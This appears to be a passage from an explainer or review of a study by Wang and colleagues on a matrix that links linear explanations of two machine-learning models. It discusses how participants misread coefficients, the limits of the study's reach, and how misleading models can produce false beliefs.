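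Three of the students who received separate explanations made a different mistake, inferring that two features were related because their coefficients were similar. But height in centimetres and height in inches need different coefficients even though they carry the same information. Pressure and temperature are closely related too, yet their coefficients have opposite signs. Conversely, two unrelated features can have the same coefficient by coincidence or because of their units.

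The matrix addresses both mistakes only for people who can read it. Of the 11 students who used it, six found the relations clear. Some liked that the cells for shared features were 1, because this showed which coefficients they did not need to relearn. A public administration student and a nursing student did not understand the matrix at all. Another complained of "too many numbers on both sides", and one preferred the separate explanation because it was simpler.

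### How far the results reach

The online participants were probably more able and more motivated than ordinary users. They had to pass screening questions and received £7, plus a bonus for accurate answers, for a session that typically lasted 70 minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such incentives encourage careful thought and that the matrix may work less well without them. They do not report how many people failed the screening, but in the similar study by Bo and colleagues, 336 people failed and 160 passed. Wang and colleagues also state in a footnote that experimenters met participants in both the interviews and the larger study face to face and could clarify minor points. This is hard to reconcile with online recruitment, but any such help would have made the interface look easier to use than it is.

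Another limit is that the explanations are linear. In the health application, they did not account for about 30 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions, so someone who had mastered the coefficients and the matrix would still often misjudge a network's prediction. The researchers outline an extension to curved effects, in which the size of a link depends on the features' values, but they have not tested it, and it would be harder to display than a grid of fixed numbers.

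The experiments covered only two models at a time. In principle, an analyst could convert coefficients to a third model by multiplying two matrices, but each approximate conversion would add error, and users would have another matrix to learn. The study also did not test simpler displays. A sentence stating that warm days tend to have low pressure might teach the relation as well as the matrix does. A single bar for all body measurements would spare users the conversion, but it would hide the detail within the group.

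Finally, because the two explanations are fitted together, a spurious coefficient in one can distort the other. Wang and colleagues expect experts to notice when a matrix contradicts what they know about the features, but other users may learn the misleading pattern.

People can understand a correct matrix and still draw false conclusions if the models themselves are misleading. In the earlier smoking example, one model of cancer risk has coefficients of 1 for chewing gum and −1 for earache, while another uses gum alone, with a coefficient of ½. A matrix can link the two exactly by converting each unit of gum in the second model to one unit of gum and half a unit of earache in the first, since 1 − ½ = ½. A user could learn this matrix, reproduce both models' predictions without error, and still believe that earaches protect against cancer.
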